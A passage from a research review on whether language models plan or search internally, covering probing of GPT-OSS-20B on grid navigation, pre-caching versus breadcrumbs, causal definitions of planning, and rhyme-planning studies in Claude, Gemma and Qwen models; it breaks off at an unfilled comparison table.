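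Schmied and colleagues also trained the smaller versions of Gemma 2 with RL, rewarding them for payoffs. After 30,000 updates, the 2-billion-parameter model tried 12% more of the available buttons, and its payoffs came closer to what it would have earned by always pressing the best one. However, supervised fine-tuning on records of UCB's choices made the model perform about as well as UCB. Training a network to predict what a good explorer does can therefore produce a similar improvement, so better exploration after RL does not show that the model has become an optimizer.

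Asking models about their effort is less informative. *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models tended to choose tasks they rated as more motivating, and that higher ratings were associated with better performance and greater effort. The paper raises the possibility that too little effort explains some apparent limits on performance. But a model might also rate tasks highly because it is good at them, in which case the ratings would not separate effort from ability.

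### A model finding its way through a grid

An agent can also fail because it misunderstands its surroundings. The grid study by Arghal and colleagues tries to identify such cases by reading the model's map from its activations.

GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, received a text map showing its position, the goal and the walls, with instructions to reach the goal in as few steps as possible. It chose one move at a time. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares and from open rooms to mazes. A standard path-finding algorithm supplied the best moves for comparison.

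The researchers showed the model the whole grid because hiding parts of it made failures too hard to interpret. With hidden squares, GPT-OSS-20B retraced its path and walked into walls. Even GPT-5.1-Thinking, a much stronger model, backtracked needlessly and headed for known dead ends. Such behaviour could come from poor memory or from a lack of goal-directedness.

On fully visible grids, 97.3% of the model's moves were optimal at the smallest size and 78.7% at the largest. In the densest mazes, the figure fell to 66.6%. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no statistically significant difference, so the model was responding to the structure of the task rather than following a habit such as favouring the upper right. Some mistakes may be due to the model's low reasoning setting, which the researchers used because the model otherwise failed to finish reasoning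 on large, dense grids.

The model could also pursue an intermediate goal. When a locked door blocked the route, it fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were toward the key. When two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the model picked up the key 67.3% of the time.

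Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games and did not always suppress this association. The prompt may have contributed, since it explained at length how to use keys, even when there was no door. The 75% figure also needs a baseline, because some wrong moves would go toward the key by chance. In open space, about half of all possible moves bring an agent closer to any given square. Overall, 97.2% of moves in this setting were still optimal, so the key distracted the model only mildly and did not replace its goal.

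### Reading the model's map

The researchers then trained probes to reconstruct the grid from the model's activations. Each probe received the coordinates of one square and activations from the end of the prompt, before the model began its written reasoning. It predicted whether the square held the agent, the goal, a wall, open space or the padding around smaller grids. A small neural network classified at most about 75% of squares correctly, compared with at most 39% for a linear probe, which can only take a weighted sum of the activations.

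The decoded maps were blurred, with the probe typically marking a cluster of squares near the goal. In the comparison of maps decoded before and after reasoning, the probe recognised 83% of true goal squares before reasoning, but only 15% of the squares it marked as the goal were correct, according to Arghal and colleagues' conference poster. The square with the highest predicted probability was the exact goal 80% of the time on the smallest grids and 20% on the largest, though the average error stayed below two steps.

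After the model wrote its reasoning, the accuracy of the decoded map fell from 75% to 60%, and the share of true goal squares the probe recognised fell from 83% to 56%. Arghal and colleagues think the activations had shifted from describing the surroundings to selecting the next move. This compares two moments in one response from one set of weights, so it does not show how training changed the model.

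The researchers tested whether mistaken beliefs explained the model's mistakes by calculating the best moves on each decoded map. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map. The figure ranged from 37.4% in the densest mazes to 88.4% in the sparsest grids that had obstacles. They conclude that many apparent failures came from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

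This explanation is plausible for some of the mistakes, but the percentage overstates the evidence for it. A wrong move can be right on an inaccurate map by chance, especially in open grids, where two of the four directions often lead toward the goal. A fair control would be to add random errors of the same size to the real grid and count how many wrong moves became right. The model's moves also fitted the real grid better overall. Averaged across grid sizes, about 87% were optimal on the real grid, compared with 82.5% on the decoded maps, so more moves were optimal only on the real grid than only on the decoded map.

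Arghal and colleagues attribute this shortfall to reducing each blurred map to one agent square and one goal square. Allowing several candidate squares did make the decoded maps fit the model's moves better than the real grid did, but having more candidates also makes it easier for a move to count as right. Alternatively, the model may not have acted on the map that the probe read, since the full grid remained in the prompt and the model could refer back to it while reasoning.

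### Decoding plans and changing moves

The same activations also carried some information about later moves. Arghal and colleagues trained a decoder to output the next ten moves all at once, so that it couldn't use its guess for one move to work out the next. The best decoder got the next move right 41.5% of the time with activations from before the written reasoning, and 66.5% of the time with activations from after it. The earlier activations gave better results for sequences of five or more moves, but even then the decoder got all five moves right only 7.3% of the time.

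Random guessing would get five moves right about 0.1% of the time, so the decoder had learned something. But uniform guessing is again a weak baseline, because a decoder can beat it by learning regularities in the paths, such as that one step left often follows another. The decoder might also have computed a path itself from the positions of the agent and the goal, though a larger decoder did not do consistently better, which is some evidence against this. Decoding also does not show whether the network uses the decoded information.

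To test whether the model used the decoded map or plan, the researchers patched activations between pairs of grids that called for different moves. Patching any one of three layers never changed the model's move in 456 attempts. Patching every layer at once changed it only at the tokens that described the grid or at the last token before the answer. Neither result shows that the model used the map or plan, because replacing every layer's activations at the grid tokens is close to giving the model a different grid, and replacing them just before the answer may carry over the other run's choice. The information may be spread over many layers, as Arghal and colleagues suggest, or the probes may have read a by-product that has little influence on the move.

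### Comparing a model before and after RL

Neither the block-stacking study nor the grid study tested a base model or compared checkpoints from before and after RL. Everitt and colleagues also left out reasoning models, because these often made up the environment's replies. The grid study used a single model that had already been through post-training. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* describes that post-training as similar to the process used for o4-mini, an earlier reasoning model. A commenter on the interim report by Arike and colleagues asked for a comparison of base and fine-tuned models, and the researchers replied that they planned one if their computing budget allowed.

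Base models don't reliably follow instructions, which makes them hard to test as agents. In *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training*, Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026) show how to run them as agents without retraining. They present the task as a log for the model to continue, and start the log with three steps from another model's attempt. They stop generation after each complete action so that the real environment can respond. Doing the same might have kept Everitt and colleagues' reasoning models from inventing the environment's responses. If a base model gives up before making any edit or repeats the same action, it gets one hint.

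With this method, the base version of Qwen3.5-35B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, solved 34.2% of a set of real software repair tasks, and the post-trained version solved 49.4%. For Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5, the figures were 37.7% and 74.0%. The most relevant change was in how often the models made a valid new edit after a failed test, which rose from 31.8% to 63.8% for Qwen3.5-35B and from 28.3% to 57.3% for MiMo-V2.5.

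Persistence of this kind looks like goal-directedness, but a model that stops may do so because it cannot find the error. The base and post-trained versions also worked under different protocols, so Qin and colleagues treat the comparison as descriptive. Format alone can have a large effect. On a sample of 100 tasks, the Qwen base model solved 4.3% when the log was in JSON, a rigid data format, and 33.0% in the format the researchers adopted. That difference is larger than the one between Qwen's base and post-trained versions.

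Base models may also have learned to act as agents from their pretraining text. Qin and colleagues followed one of their own models through pretraining, and its success rate rose from 10.2% to 27.3% in the stage that introduced records resembling agents' work. That stage also let the model handle longer text, so the records may not explain the whole increase. But the model was still learning by prediction when it became much more likely to edit files and test its changes.

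Besides a shared format, the capability-adjusted score would require researchers to measure each checkpoint's abilities separately, because RL may change them, and to make sure that the base model shows its full ability on the subtasks. Suppose a base model imitates a careless builder and measures each block once, whether measuring is its whole task or part of a larger one. If its full-use return and its achieved return are both 16.5 cm, it scores 1. After RL, it measures carefully when that is its only task and slightly less carefully within the larger task. Its full-use return is now 18 cm and its achieved return is 17.5 cm. With a random return of 15 cm, its score falls to 0.83, even though it measures more carefully than it did before RL.

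Testing the subtasks with several prompts and using the best result would reduce this error. Researchers should also report the three returns along with the score, since the ratio becomes unstable when a weak model's full-use return is close to chance. If a model that fully used its abilities would build a tower only 0.3 cm taller than random choice would, a 0.1 cm difference in the height of its tower changes the score by a third.

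To compare checkpoints from before and after RL in the grid study, researchers would have to show both the same grids and train probes for each. They could also give both the same written reasoning, so that differences in activations came from the weights and not from the text. A clearer map after RL would show only that the model represented the grid better. To show that RL had made the model more goal-directed, researchers would need evidence that the represented goal had more control over its moves. For example, they could test whether changing the goal representation redirected the tuned model but not the base model.

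The choice of checkpoints also matters, because a base model and a finished product usually differ by several stages of training. The Olmo 3 models are suitable because their development separates these stages. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) reports that the reasoning version went through supervised fine-tuning, then preference training, then RL with verifiable rewards. Comparing the checkpoints from before and after RL would isolate its effect on a model that already follows instructions. The technical report, *Olmo 3* (2025), also covers RL applied directly to the base model, which would show what RL does without the earlier fine-tuning.

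## What separates planning from prediction inside a network?

In the grid study, a decoder could read some of the model's later moves from its activations, but patching gave no evidence that the model used that information. Similarly, in text, a probe may detect a word several tokens before the model writes it, even if the model did not choose that word in advance and work toward it.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that prints 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. When the model reaches 6, a probe could learn to predict that 12 will come three numbers later. But the model only has to add 2 each time, and nothing about 12 influences the 8 or the 10.

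They also tested whether a model uses the information a probe can read. They gave several models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for one more sentence that introduced a new animal. A probe used activations from the end of the prompt to predict which of four common animals would appear. For Llama-3-8B, it scored between 0.6 and 0.7 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The researchers then replaced the activations at that last token, in every layer, with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. The other prompt's animal appeared less than 10% of the time, and usually the animal did not change. The information at the position the probe read therefore had little control over the story, though a plan could still have been stored elsewhere, because the researchers left all the earlier tokens' activations in place.

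### Computing early or leaving breadcrumbs

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, propose two explanations for why a network trained to predict the next token would hold information about later ones. In pre-caching, the network computes information because it will be useful at later positions, even though it does not help predict the next token. In the breadcrumbs explanation, the network computes only what helps predict the next token, and the same information happens to be useful later.

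Pre-caching is possible because nearly all language models are transformers, in which each position can read what earlier positions computed, through a mechanism called attention. Training can therefore respond to a prediction error late in a text by also adjusting the computations at earlier positions. Wu and colleagues blocked these earlier adjustments, so that training improved each position's computation only for its own prediction, a method they call myopic training. The resulting increase in prediction error, the myopia gap, measures how much the model gains from pre-caching.

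They first built a task that rewards pre-caching. At each position n, the network receives a random number xₙ and a switch zₙ that is 0 or 1, and it must output

yₙ = zₙ·[sin(10xₙ₋₁) + … + sin(10xₙ₋₁₀)] + (1 − zₙ)·xₙ.

The network repeats the current number when the switch is 0, and adds up the sines of ten times each of the ten previous numbers when it is 1. It never needs sin(10xₙ) at position n, but computing it there means a later position doesn't have to compute ten sines at once. When the switch was on 30% of the time, ordinary two-layer networks had an error of 0.003, while myopic ones had an error of 1.03, not much better than the 1.26 from always answering zero. Ordinary networks computed the sines early even when the switch was on only 1% of the time, although about 90% of those values were never needed.

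English text gave a different result. With the GPT-2 architecture, the error was 3.28 after ordinary training and 3.40 after myopic training. A version that could not read earlier tokens had an error of 5.33, so the myopic model kept about 94% of the benefit of context. This supports the breadcrumbs explanation, at least for a small model and passages of 64 tokens. Pre-caching became more important in larger models, up to 2.8 billion parameters. However, those runs started from models that had already been trained in the ordinary way, so part of the gap could come from having to undo what they had learned.

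Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, add a third explanation. A transformer applies the same weights at every position, so a feature that is useful at one position may also appear at others where it isn't. They also found a much larger myopia gap in tiny models trained on children's stories, with errors of 3.29 and 2.53. This gap is hard to compare with the one Wu and colleagues found, because Rofin and colleagues' version of myopic training also stops later errors from training the weights through which a position reads earlier ones, while Wu and colleagues' version lets those weights learn.

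Rofin and colleagues then tested whether pre-caching explains why later tokens are readable in Gemma 2. They removed one feature at a time and compared the effect on later predictions with the effect on the next one. Features that mattered mostly for later predictions are the most likely to be pre-cached, but they contributed less to a linear readout of later tokens than features that mattered mostly for the next token. This is good evidence that breadcrumbs account for much of what probes read in ordinary text. But the result is a correlation across many features and passages, so it does not rule out planning in particular tasks, such as writing a rhyme.

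### Two causal definitions of planning

Hanna and Ameisen define planning by what a representation causes. The model must have an internal representation of some later word or concept that meets two conditions:

1. Forward planning: the representation causes the model to write that word at least two tokens later.
2. Backward planning: the representation also causes the model to write a context that suits the word.

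One definition of planning requires a model's representation of a future word to cause both that word and the words leading up to it. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model might represent Austin as soon as it reads "Texas", and removing that representation might stop it from writing "Austin". This would be forward planning. But the model would write "is" whether or not it knew the capital, so the representation of Austin probably doesn't cause it to write "is".

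A model should continue the prompt "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an accountant". Suppose a feature for "accountant" is active at "is". The model meets the first condition if the feature causes it to write "accountant" two tokens later, and the second if the feature also makes it write "an" instead of "a". To test the second condition, Hanna and Ameisen set such features to zero when the model had chosen the right article and multiplied them by five when it had chosen the wrong one. If the model plans, zeroing the features should make the right article less likely, and amplifying them should make it more likely.

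One objection is that the "accountant" feature might promote "an" directly because the two often occur together. To test this, Hanna and Ameisen repeated the interventions with all other features frozen. The effects became much weaker, so much of the influence must have passed through other features, such as those that promote "a" or "an". Another objection is that the model might treat "an accountant" as one long word. Hanna and Ameisen reply that models also plan in sentences like "there is 1 dog left", where "is 1" is much less plausible as a single word. This reply is reasonable, but both examples involve looking only one word past the next.

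Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, use a different definition. They first ask which tokens a feature would promote if it acted directly on the output. If a later token ranks near the top, the feature encodes that token. They then suppress the feature at an earlier position and let the model write the text again. The feature counts as a plan if three things happen:

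1. The next token changes.
2. At least one token between the next token and the later one changes.
3. The later token disappears from the text.

They call a case improvisation if suppressing the feature matters only right before the later token. They leave a case undecided if the later token already appears in the prompt or if suppression turns the output into nonsense. The second exclusion is important because breaking the model could also produce all three changes.

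By this definition, a model cannot plan "an accountant", because "an" is the next token, "accountant" is the later one, and there is no token between them to change. Nainani and colleagues say their criteria work at any distance, but they work for adjacent tokens only without the second requirement.

A longer phrase, "an experienced accountant", can meet the definition from Nainani and colleagues. Suppose that suppressing the "accountant" feature makes the model write "a careful bookkeeper" instead. The next token and the word in between have both changed, and "accountant" is gone. But "an" was there to match "experienced", and an experienced person could have almost any profession. Because the opening words did not particularly suit "accountant", this case would be doubtful under Hanna and Ameisen's second condition. Their definition is stricter about whether the earlier words fit the later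 one, while the definition from Nainani and colleagues is stricter about how far ahead the model has to look.

It is harder to measure whether a line fits its intended rhyme than whether the line changes. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) measures fit in rhyming couplets by removing the first line and the last word of the second, then asking the model to supply the missing word. The model can no longer see what the word should rhyme with, so if it still produces the intended rhyme more often than chance, the rest of the second line must have been leading to it.

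### Planning can be part of prediction

Planning in Hanna and Ameisen's sense differs from pre-caching. A representation of "accountant" can count as planning, but it helps the model predict "an", so Wu and colleagues would class it as a breadcrumb rather than pre-caching. The early representation of Austin does not help predict "is", so it could be pre-caching, but it fails the test for backward planning.

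A good predictor needs to plan in this limited sense. The probability of "an" is the total probability of all continuations that begin with "an", so estimating it well requires accounting for which nouns might follow. A base model could therefore meet both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions while only predicting text.

Hanna and Ameisen suggest that RL may put more pressure on models to plan than pretraining does, though they did not test the idea. During pretraining, a model that prefers "a" where the text has "an" is penalised for that token, but it then continues from the correct "an", so it never has to finish a sentence that it started badly. In RL, the model continues from its own words, and a poor early choice can lower the score of the whole response.

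### What planning lacks to count as search

A model can write "an" because it already represents "accountant" as a later word, without having evaluated any other word. *Searching for Search* (NicholasKees and janus, 2022) describes typical search algorithms as generating candidate solutions, evaluating them and using the results to narrow the options. A model that searched this way might represent "accountant", "bookkeeper" and "auditor", score how well each fits, and write the article that goes with the best one.

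Evidence that a model represents several candidates is the easiest part to find. Nainani and colleagues describe a model with features for two competing tokens in a formula. In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) compressed models' activations into short codes and measured how much information different codes shared. They found that the models kept information about correct continuations they did not write. But any predictor has to spread probability over several continuations, so we should expect traces of alternatives even without search.

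Evaluation is harder to establish. The feature for "accountant" might be stronger than the one for "bookkeeper" only because "accountant" more often follows such descriptions. To show that the model was evaluating the candidates, researchers could keep them the same and change the criterion, for example by asking for a job title that starts with b. The "bookkeeper" feature should then become stronger relative to the "accountant" feature. To show selection, they could strengthen the "bookkeeper" feature directly and check that the model switches to that word and changes the article before it from "an" to "a".

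A language model does not seem to search merely by giving a probability to every token in its vocabulary before one is picked. A commenter on *searching for searching for search*, a reply to the 2022 essay, argued that it does. The reply's author answered that the network's real output is the whole set of probabilities, which it can produce without any search. Those probabilities can come from learned associations, without the network comparing what each choice would lead to.

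The same post lists ten operations that a search might use, including eliminating, merging and comparing options. It concludes that a definition broad enough to cover every search would be useless for finding one in a network. Under such a definition, even a thermostat could count as searching over "up" and "down". The post suggests looking for single operations first, such as evaluation, and working outward from there.

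Testing a network for candidate solutions can also miss a search. NicholasKees and janus point out that people often search over constraints instead of complete solutions. A chess player may look for threats that any good plan must deal with, and only later consider particular moves. A probe for candidate moves would find nothing at that stage. NicholasKees and janus also give reasons to doubt that transformers search much within a single forward pass. Information moves through a fixed number of layers and never returns to an earlier one, so a network that needed to evaluate options repeatedly would have to learn the evaluation separately in different layers.

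### A ladder of evidence

These distinctions can be arranged as a ladder, in which each rung makes a stronger claim about the network.

| Rung | What researchers would have to show | What could still be true |
|---|---|---|
| Decodable information | A probe reads a later word or action better than suitable baselines do | The network does not use the information, or the future was simply predictable |
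| Causal plan | Changing the representation changes the later word and makes the words before it fit the new one | The network retrieved a single target without comparing it with others |
| Search | The network represents several candidates and scores them, and the scores determine its output | The criterion applies only to this task or comes from the prompt |
| Search under a stable objective | The same internal criterion guides searches across many tasks and prompts | The objective may change with further training or in untested situations |

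Ma and Rui (2026) show in *Where's the Plan?* that a model can meet the first rung with little evidence of the second. In most of the models they tested, a probe could read the coming rhyme at the end of a line, but patching the activations there had almost no effect. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports suggestive evidence for the third rung in a network that plays Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle.

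A network that fails a test at a lower level may still meet the criteria for a higher one. It could search using representations that a simple probe cannot read. It could also search only one step ahead without planning any later output, like the chess program that looks up the result of each legal move.

A system on the third rung can already be an optimizer under the 2019 definition if it explicitly represents the criterion it uses, because that definition does not require the objective to last. NicholasKees and janus expect a general-purpose search to take its target as an input, so the same machinery could look for a rhyme in one prompt and a bug in the next. Finding such a search would not show that the model has a lasting goal, and *searching for searching for search* warns that most searches in networks may have no consistent objective. To place a system on the top rung, researchers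 would have to find the part of the network that supplies the target and show that it supplies the same one across prompts that ask for different things. Changing that part should then redirect the model's behaviour on all of those prompts.

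## Do language models choose a word before writing the words that lead to it?

The last word of a rhyming couplet has to rhyme with the first line and make sense after the words just before it. A model could write the second line word by word and look for a rhyme at the end, or pick a rhyme first and write toward it. Researchers have therefore made couplets their main test of planning in language models. The best evidence that a model writes toward a rhyme comes from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Studies of open-weight models have reached different conclusions about whether those models do the same.

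### The carrot couplet

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They traced "rabbit" back through an attribution graph, using a simplified version of the network with 30 million features. An important part of the path ran through the line break, before the model had begun the second line. There, features for the sound of "it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit", and these later promoted the final word. The researchers had expected the model to improvise, combining features for sound and meaning only at the end of the line to produce "rabbit".

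The researchers then changed these features in the real model. When they suppressed "rabbit" at the line break, the model tended to end the line on "habit" instead. The middle of the line also changed, because the "rabbit" features had been promoting features for comparisons, which led to the word "like". Without them, the model wrote lines with no comparison, such as "His hunger was a powerful habit". This is evidence for both forward and backward planning, as defined in the previous section. Suppressing "rabbit" while adding a feature for a new word, "green", had no effect at any token other than the line break, so the model seems to settle on its ending there.

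Lindsey and colleagues tested this more widely by injecting "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 randomly chosen poems. The second line ended in the injected word in 70% of cases. For example, a first line about the moon's gentle light normally led to "Illuminating the peaceful night", but with "green" injected it led to "Upon the meadow's verdant green". Other lines fit their new ending less well. A poem about a bot named Claude continued "who tried to be helpful and green", where nothing earlier in the line leads up to "green". The 70% therefore measures how often the injection controlled the last word, not how well the rest of the line fit it.

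Injection also shows how the model uses a word that researchers supply, but it doesn't measure how often the model chooses one in advance by itself. Lindsey and colleagues found features for a planned word in about half of the poems they investigated. Their simplified network may have missed such features in the other half, or the model may not always plan. Across all the behaviours they studied, their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from those successes.

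In a summary for general readers, Anthropic wrote that Claude plans "many words ahead". In the carrot couplet, the planned word was the seventh word after the line break. Maar and colleagues point out that nobody outside the company can repeat the experiment, because Claude's weights are not public. They and others have looked for the same mechanism in models that anyone can download.

### Gemma-2-2B improvises

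Nainani and colleagues gave the carrot prompt to the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with 2 billion parameters. The model wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", which rhymes. The researchers checked each step of the line for features that met their criteria for planning and found none. Features that promote "habit" affected the output only just before that word. At that point, they combined with features for sounds such as "et" and features for compulsion, which were active on phrases like "had to grab". This resembles the improvisation that Lindsey and colleagues had expected to find in Claude.

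Gemma-2-2B did meet the criteria for planning on 13 of the 60 programming problems it solved. The researchers classified 11 others as improvisation and reached neither verdict on the remaining 36. One problem asked for the nth tetrahedral number (the number of balls in a triangular pyramid n layers high), and the model used the formula n(n + 1)(n + 2)/6. When the researchers suppressed a feature that promotes the token "2", the model stopped using the formula and tried to calculate each number from the previous one, but its code failed the tests.

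This example is weaker evidence of planning than it appears. Nainani and colleagues trace the plan for "2" back to the word "find" near the start of the prompt. The model processes that word before the prompt names the kind of number to find, so its activity there cannot be a plan for this particular formula. A feature can apparently meet the criteria for a plan when it only makes a common token more likely, so the true number of planned solutions may be lower than 13.

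### Qwen3 plans one word ahead

Hanna and Ameisen found good evidence of very short-range planning in Alibaba's Qwen3 models. They tested five sizes, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on 458 descriptions of professions and objects that called for "a" or "an" before the noun. The two smallest models always chose "a", while the largest chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it.

The smaller models failed even when they had worked out the right answer. In a similar task about counting animals, they computed the correct number but did not use it to choose the verb, and wrote sentences like "there are 1 dog". The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models had far fewer active features for the coming noun when they got "an" wrong than when they got it right. Amplifying the features that were active corrected many of the errors, so these models had learned a connection from the noun to the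 article but did not use it reliably.

Removing these features made "an" less likely but left "a" nearly unchanged, presumably because a model can write the more common article by default. In Spanish, where the noun determines whether "the" is "el" or "la", the models had few features for the coming noun, and changing them had little effect. In Chinese, a measure word comes before the noun and depends on it. When the researchers swapped in features for a different noun in a test of only ten sentences, the measure word changed as expected in 20 to 52% of cases, with larger models generally doing better.

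Couplets require a model to look further ahead. Hanna and Ameisen collected 985 first lines, and the 14-billion-parameter model found a full rhyme for about 60% of them. Its features suggest that it writes most of the second line with little regard for the rhyme. Toward the end, features that mark an approaching line ending make it attend back to the end of the first line. It then retrieves the sound it has to match and produces a word with that sound. When the researchers amplified the line-ending features early in the line, all the models except the smallest rhymed more than two tokens too soon.

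They also replaced the sound features at the end of the first line with those from another couplet. The larger models then switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, and the words leading up to it changed as well. To test whether the new words suited the new rhyme better, the researchers removed the last word and had the steered model supply it again. It produced the new rhyme about as often from the original words as from the rewritten ones. They conclude that the models plan forward in couplets but show little backward planning.

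In a few exceptions, a feature for a specific word was active before the model wrote the phrase ending in that word, such as a feature for "night" before "in the night". The researchers amplified such features while the models continued the openings of children's stories. Even in the largest model, at most 10% of the continuations contained the feature's word, stayed coherent and changed the preceding words to suit it.

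### Evidence that planning is common

By contrast, Maar and colleagues call implicit planning a universal mechanism, based on 23 open-weight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. To steer a model from one rhyme to another, they averaged its activations over 85 first lines for each rhyme and added the difference between the two averages at a single token. Gemma 2 9B normally followed a line about a bird's wing with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". Steered toward words that rhyme with "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". Most models produced the new rhyme about as often as they rhymed without steering.

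They also found, using the test of fit described in the previous section, that all the models wrote second lines that still led to the intended rhyme more often than chance after the first line was removed. This seems to contradict the Qwen3 result, but Hanna and Ameisen left the first line in place, so the model could find a rhyme there whatever the intervening words were. Their test could easily miss a modest effect of those words.

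The test without the first line is more sensitive, but subject matter could also explain a positive result. If the first line ends in "night", the second may well be about darkness, which makes "light" a likely last word even without a plan. Maar and colleagues set their chance level by how often other rhymes turned up, which does not rule out this explanation. Steering partly addresses the problem by changing the rhyme while keeping the first line the same. But an average over lines that end in words like "light" and "night" may represent their subject as well as their sound.

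The location of the steering also matters. According to Ma and Rui, Maar and colleagues found that most models responded to steering at the last word of the first line. Changing a model's activations there is close to changing the word itself, so a different rhyme shows that the model rhymes with what it has read, but not that it had already picked an ending. An effect at the line break, where Claude's candidate endings appeared, would be more informative.

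### One open model uses the line break

Ma and Rui compared the two positions in Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models with up to 70 billion parameters. They used pairs of first lines that differed only in the last word, such as "fright" and "fear", and copied activations from one run into the other.

In Gemma-3-27B, copying the activations at the rhyme word in the early layers redirected the rhyme, but this largely stopped working around layer 30 of 62. Copying at the line break began to work at about the same depth and redirected 63% of completions at its peak. In every other model, copying at the line break had almost no effect. Even copying all layers there at once redirected at most 7% of completions. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama, it redirected 2%, while copying all layers at the rhyme word redirected 75%.

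The researchers traced the shift in Gemma-3-27B to five attention heads, the units that move information from one position to another. At the line break, three of them attended almost entirely to the rhyme word. Replacing only what the five heads carried from that word redirected 57% of completions, about 90% of the peak effect. Replacing five random heads had no effect.

These figures come from only five pairs of prompts, and at the best layer the success rate ranged from 40 to 90% across pairs. A separate steering test with ten rhyme sounds gave the same overall pattern, so the shift looks real. It is less clear that Gemma-3-27B plans the way Claude does. The test counted any word with the new rhyme as a success, so the model may represent only a rhyme sound at the line break, not a chosen word. The prompts also supplied the opening words of the second line, such as "and hoped that", so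 the model could not change them.

### Paragraphs, paths and shifting plans

In *Parascopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) looked for plans longer than a line by trying to recover the next paragraph from Llama-3.2-3B's activations at a paragraph break. In one method, they placed those activations in a copy of the model that was given no other text and let it write. In another, they trained a linear map to convert the activations into a code that a separate network could turn into text.

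They then measured how similar the result was to the paragraph the model had written. The transplanted activations scored 0.43 and the linear map 0.55. A copy with no information scored 0.20, and one that saw the first five tokens of the real paragraph scored 0.50. Regenerating the paragraph with the whole context scored 0.82. The linear map recovered at least a related subject in 76% of cases, but rarely more than basic details. Attempts to decode an outline of the whole text worked less well.

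Much of this information could be in the activations without a plan. The prompts described the document and listed topics to cover, so the subject may come from the prompt. The activations at the break also have to predict the next token, which can reveal a good deal about the paragraph. Pochinkov and colleagues define planning as decodability and say that its causal role needs further study. In Gemma-2-9B, they recovered little about the next paragraph just before the break (a similarity of 0.12) and much more at the break itself (0.48). That suggests the model encodes a new topic only when it is about to write about it.

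How far ahead a model represents its output also depends on what it has learned to do. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues trained small networks on artificial tasks and measured how much information the activations before any output shared with the activations that produced each later token. For sentences from an artificial grammar, the shared information fell to about a fifth of its initial value by the tenth token. In another task, the network received a jumbled list of links and had to find a path from a start to a goal. On short paths, the early activations shared more information with the second intermediate step than with the first. The researchers compare this to working backward from the goal, but note that the links leave less uncertainty about the step next to the goal.

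A plan that a probe detects early may change later. Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, argue that a prompt written by a person is slightly unfamiliar to a model, so the model's first plan relies heavily on general expectations. They argue that the plan shifts and then settles as the model's own text accumulates. They asked Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B for 60 random guesses at people's heights, and used the activations to predict the number about three guesses ahead. Late in the sequence, these predictions explained nearly 80% of the variation for Llama and close to 100% for Qwen.

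The researchers interpret this as a growing commitment to a plan. A simpler explanation is that the models fell into a regular pattern, which would make later numbers as predictable as the next even number in 0, 2, 4, 6. The models always wrote their most likely token, which encourages repetition, and a nearly perfect forecast would be unlikely if the numbers were independent random guesses.

In a second experiment, the models continued a list of numbers drawn from a bell curve. Yan and colleagues predicted that the first number a model added would be less biased if the model had written the list itself. For Llama, that number was significantly closer to the true average in three of seven conditions, but significantly further away in two. For Qwen, no difference was significant. These results support the theory only weakly, and because the experiment measured only outputs, it doesn't show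 whether the models' activations contain a plan.

### Do models compare their candidates?

Search requires a model to evaluate candidates as well as represent them. The carrot couplet comes closest to showing search. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were both active at the line break, and the model tended to use "habit" when the researchers suppressed "rabbit". This shows that the model represented alternatives and that the features at the line break influenced which one it wrote, but not that the model evaluated them.

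This evidence does not show that the model evaluated "rabbit" and "habit". Features for a sound activated words with that sound, as we would expect from a learned association. The word "carrot" could also strengthen "rabbit" by association. Researchers could apply the previous section's test for evaluation by asking for an ending that is not an animal and checking whether "habit" becomes more active than "rabbit" before the second line begins.

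The injection experiment gives a small reason to doubt that Claude checks a candidate word once it is active. "Green" does not rhyme with "light", so a check against the rhyme should have rejected it, but the model still wrote toward it. However, a strong injection might overwhelm such a check, and the check could have rejected the injected word in some of the 30% of cases where injection failed.

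Nainani and colleagues found that the base version of Gemma-2-2B had active features for both "2" and a minus sign as it was about to write the tetrahedral formula. The model chose the minus sign and gave a wrong answer. When the researchers suppressed the minus-sign feature, the model wrote the correct formula. The two tokens evidently competed, but the stronger feature could determine the output without the model estimating which formula was right.

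Each puzzle given to the path-finding networks contained two correct paths and a decoy. When a network solved a puzzle, its early activations held more information about the correct path it did not write than about the decoy, 7.6 times as much for short paths and 1.45 times as much for long ones. The network had therefore distinguished valid paths from an invalid one to some extent. It might have done so by scoring complete paths, but following links back from the goal would also find both correct paths and miss a decoy that did not lead there. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues measured only how much information the activations shared with each path, so their results do not show which process the network used or whether the unused path affected its choice.

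In the previous section's terms, the carrot couplet is good evidence for a causal plan, but the evidence for search is incomplete because none of these studies shows a model evaluating its candidates.

### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement over couplets comes from the tests themselves.

| Study | Models | What the researchers changed | What counted as an effect |
|---|---|---|---|
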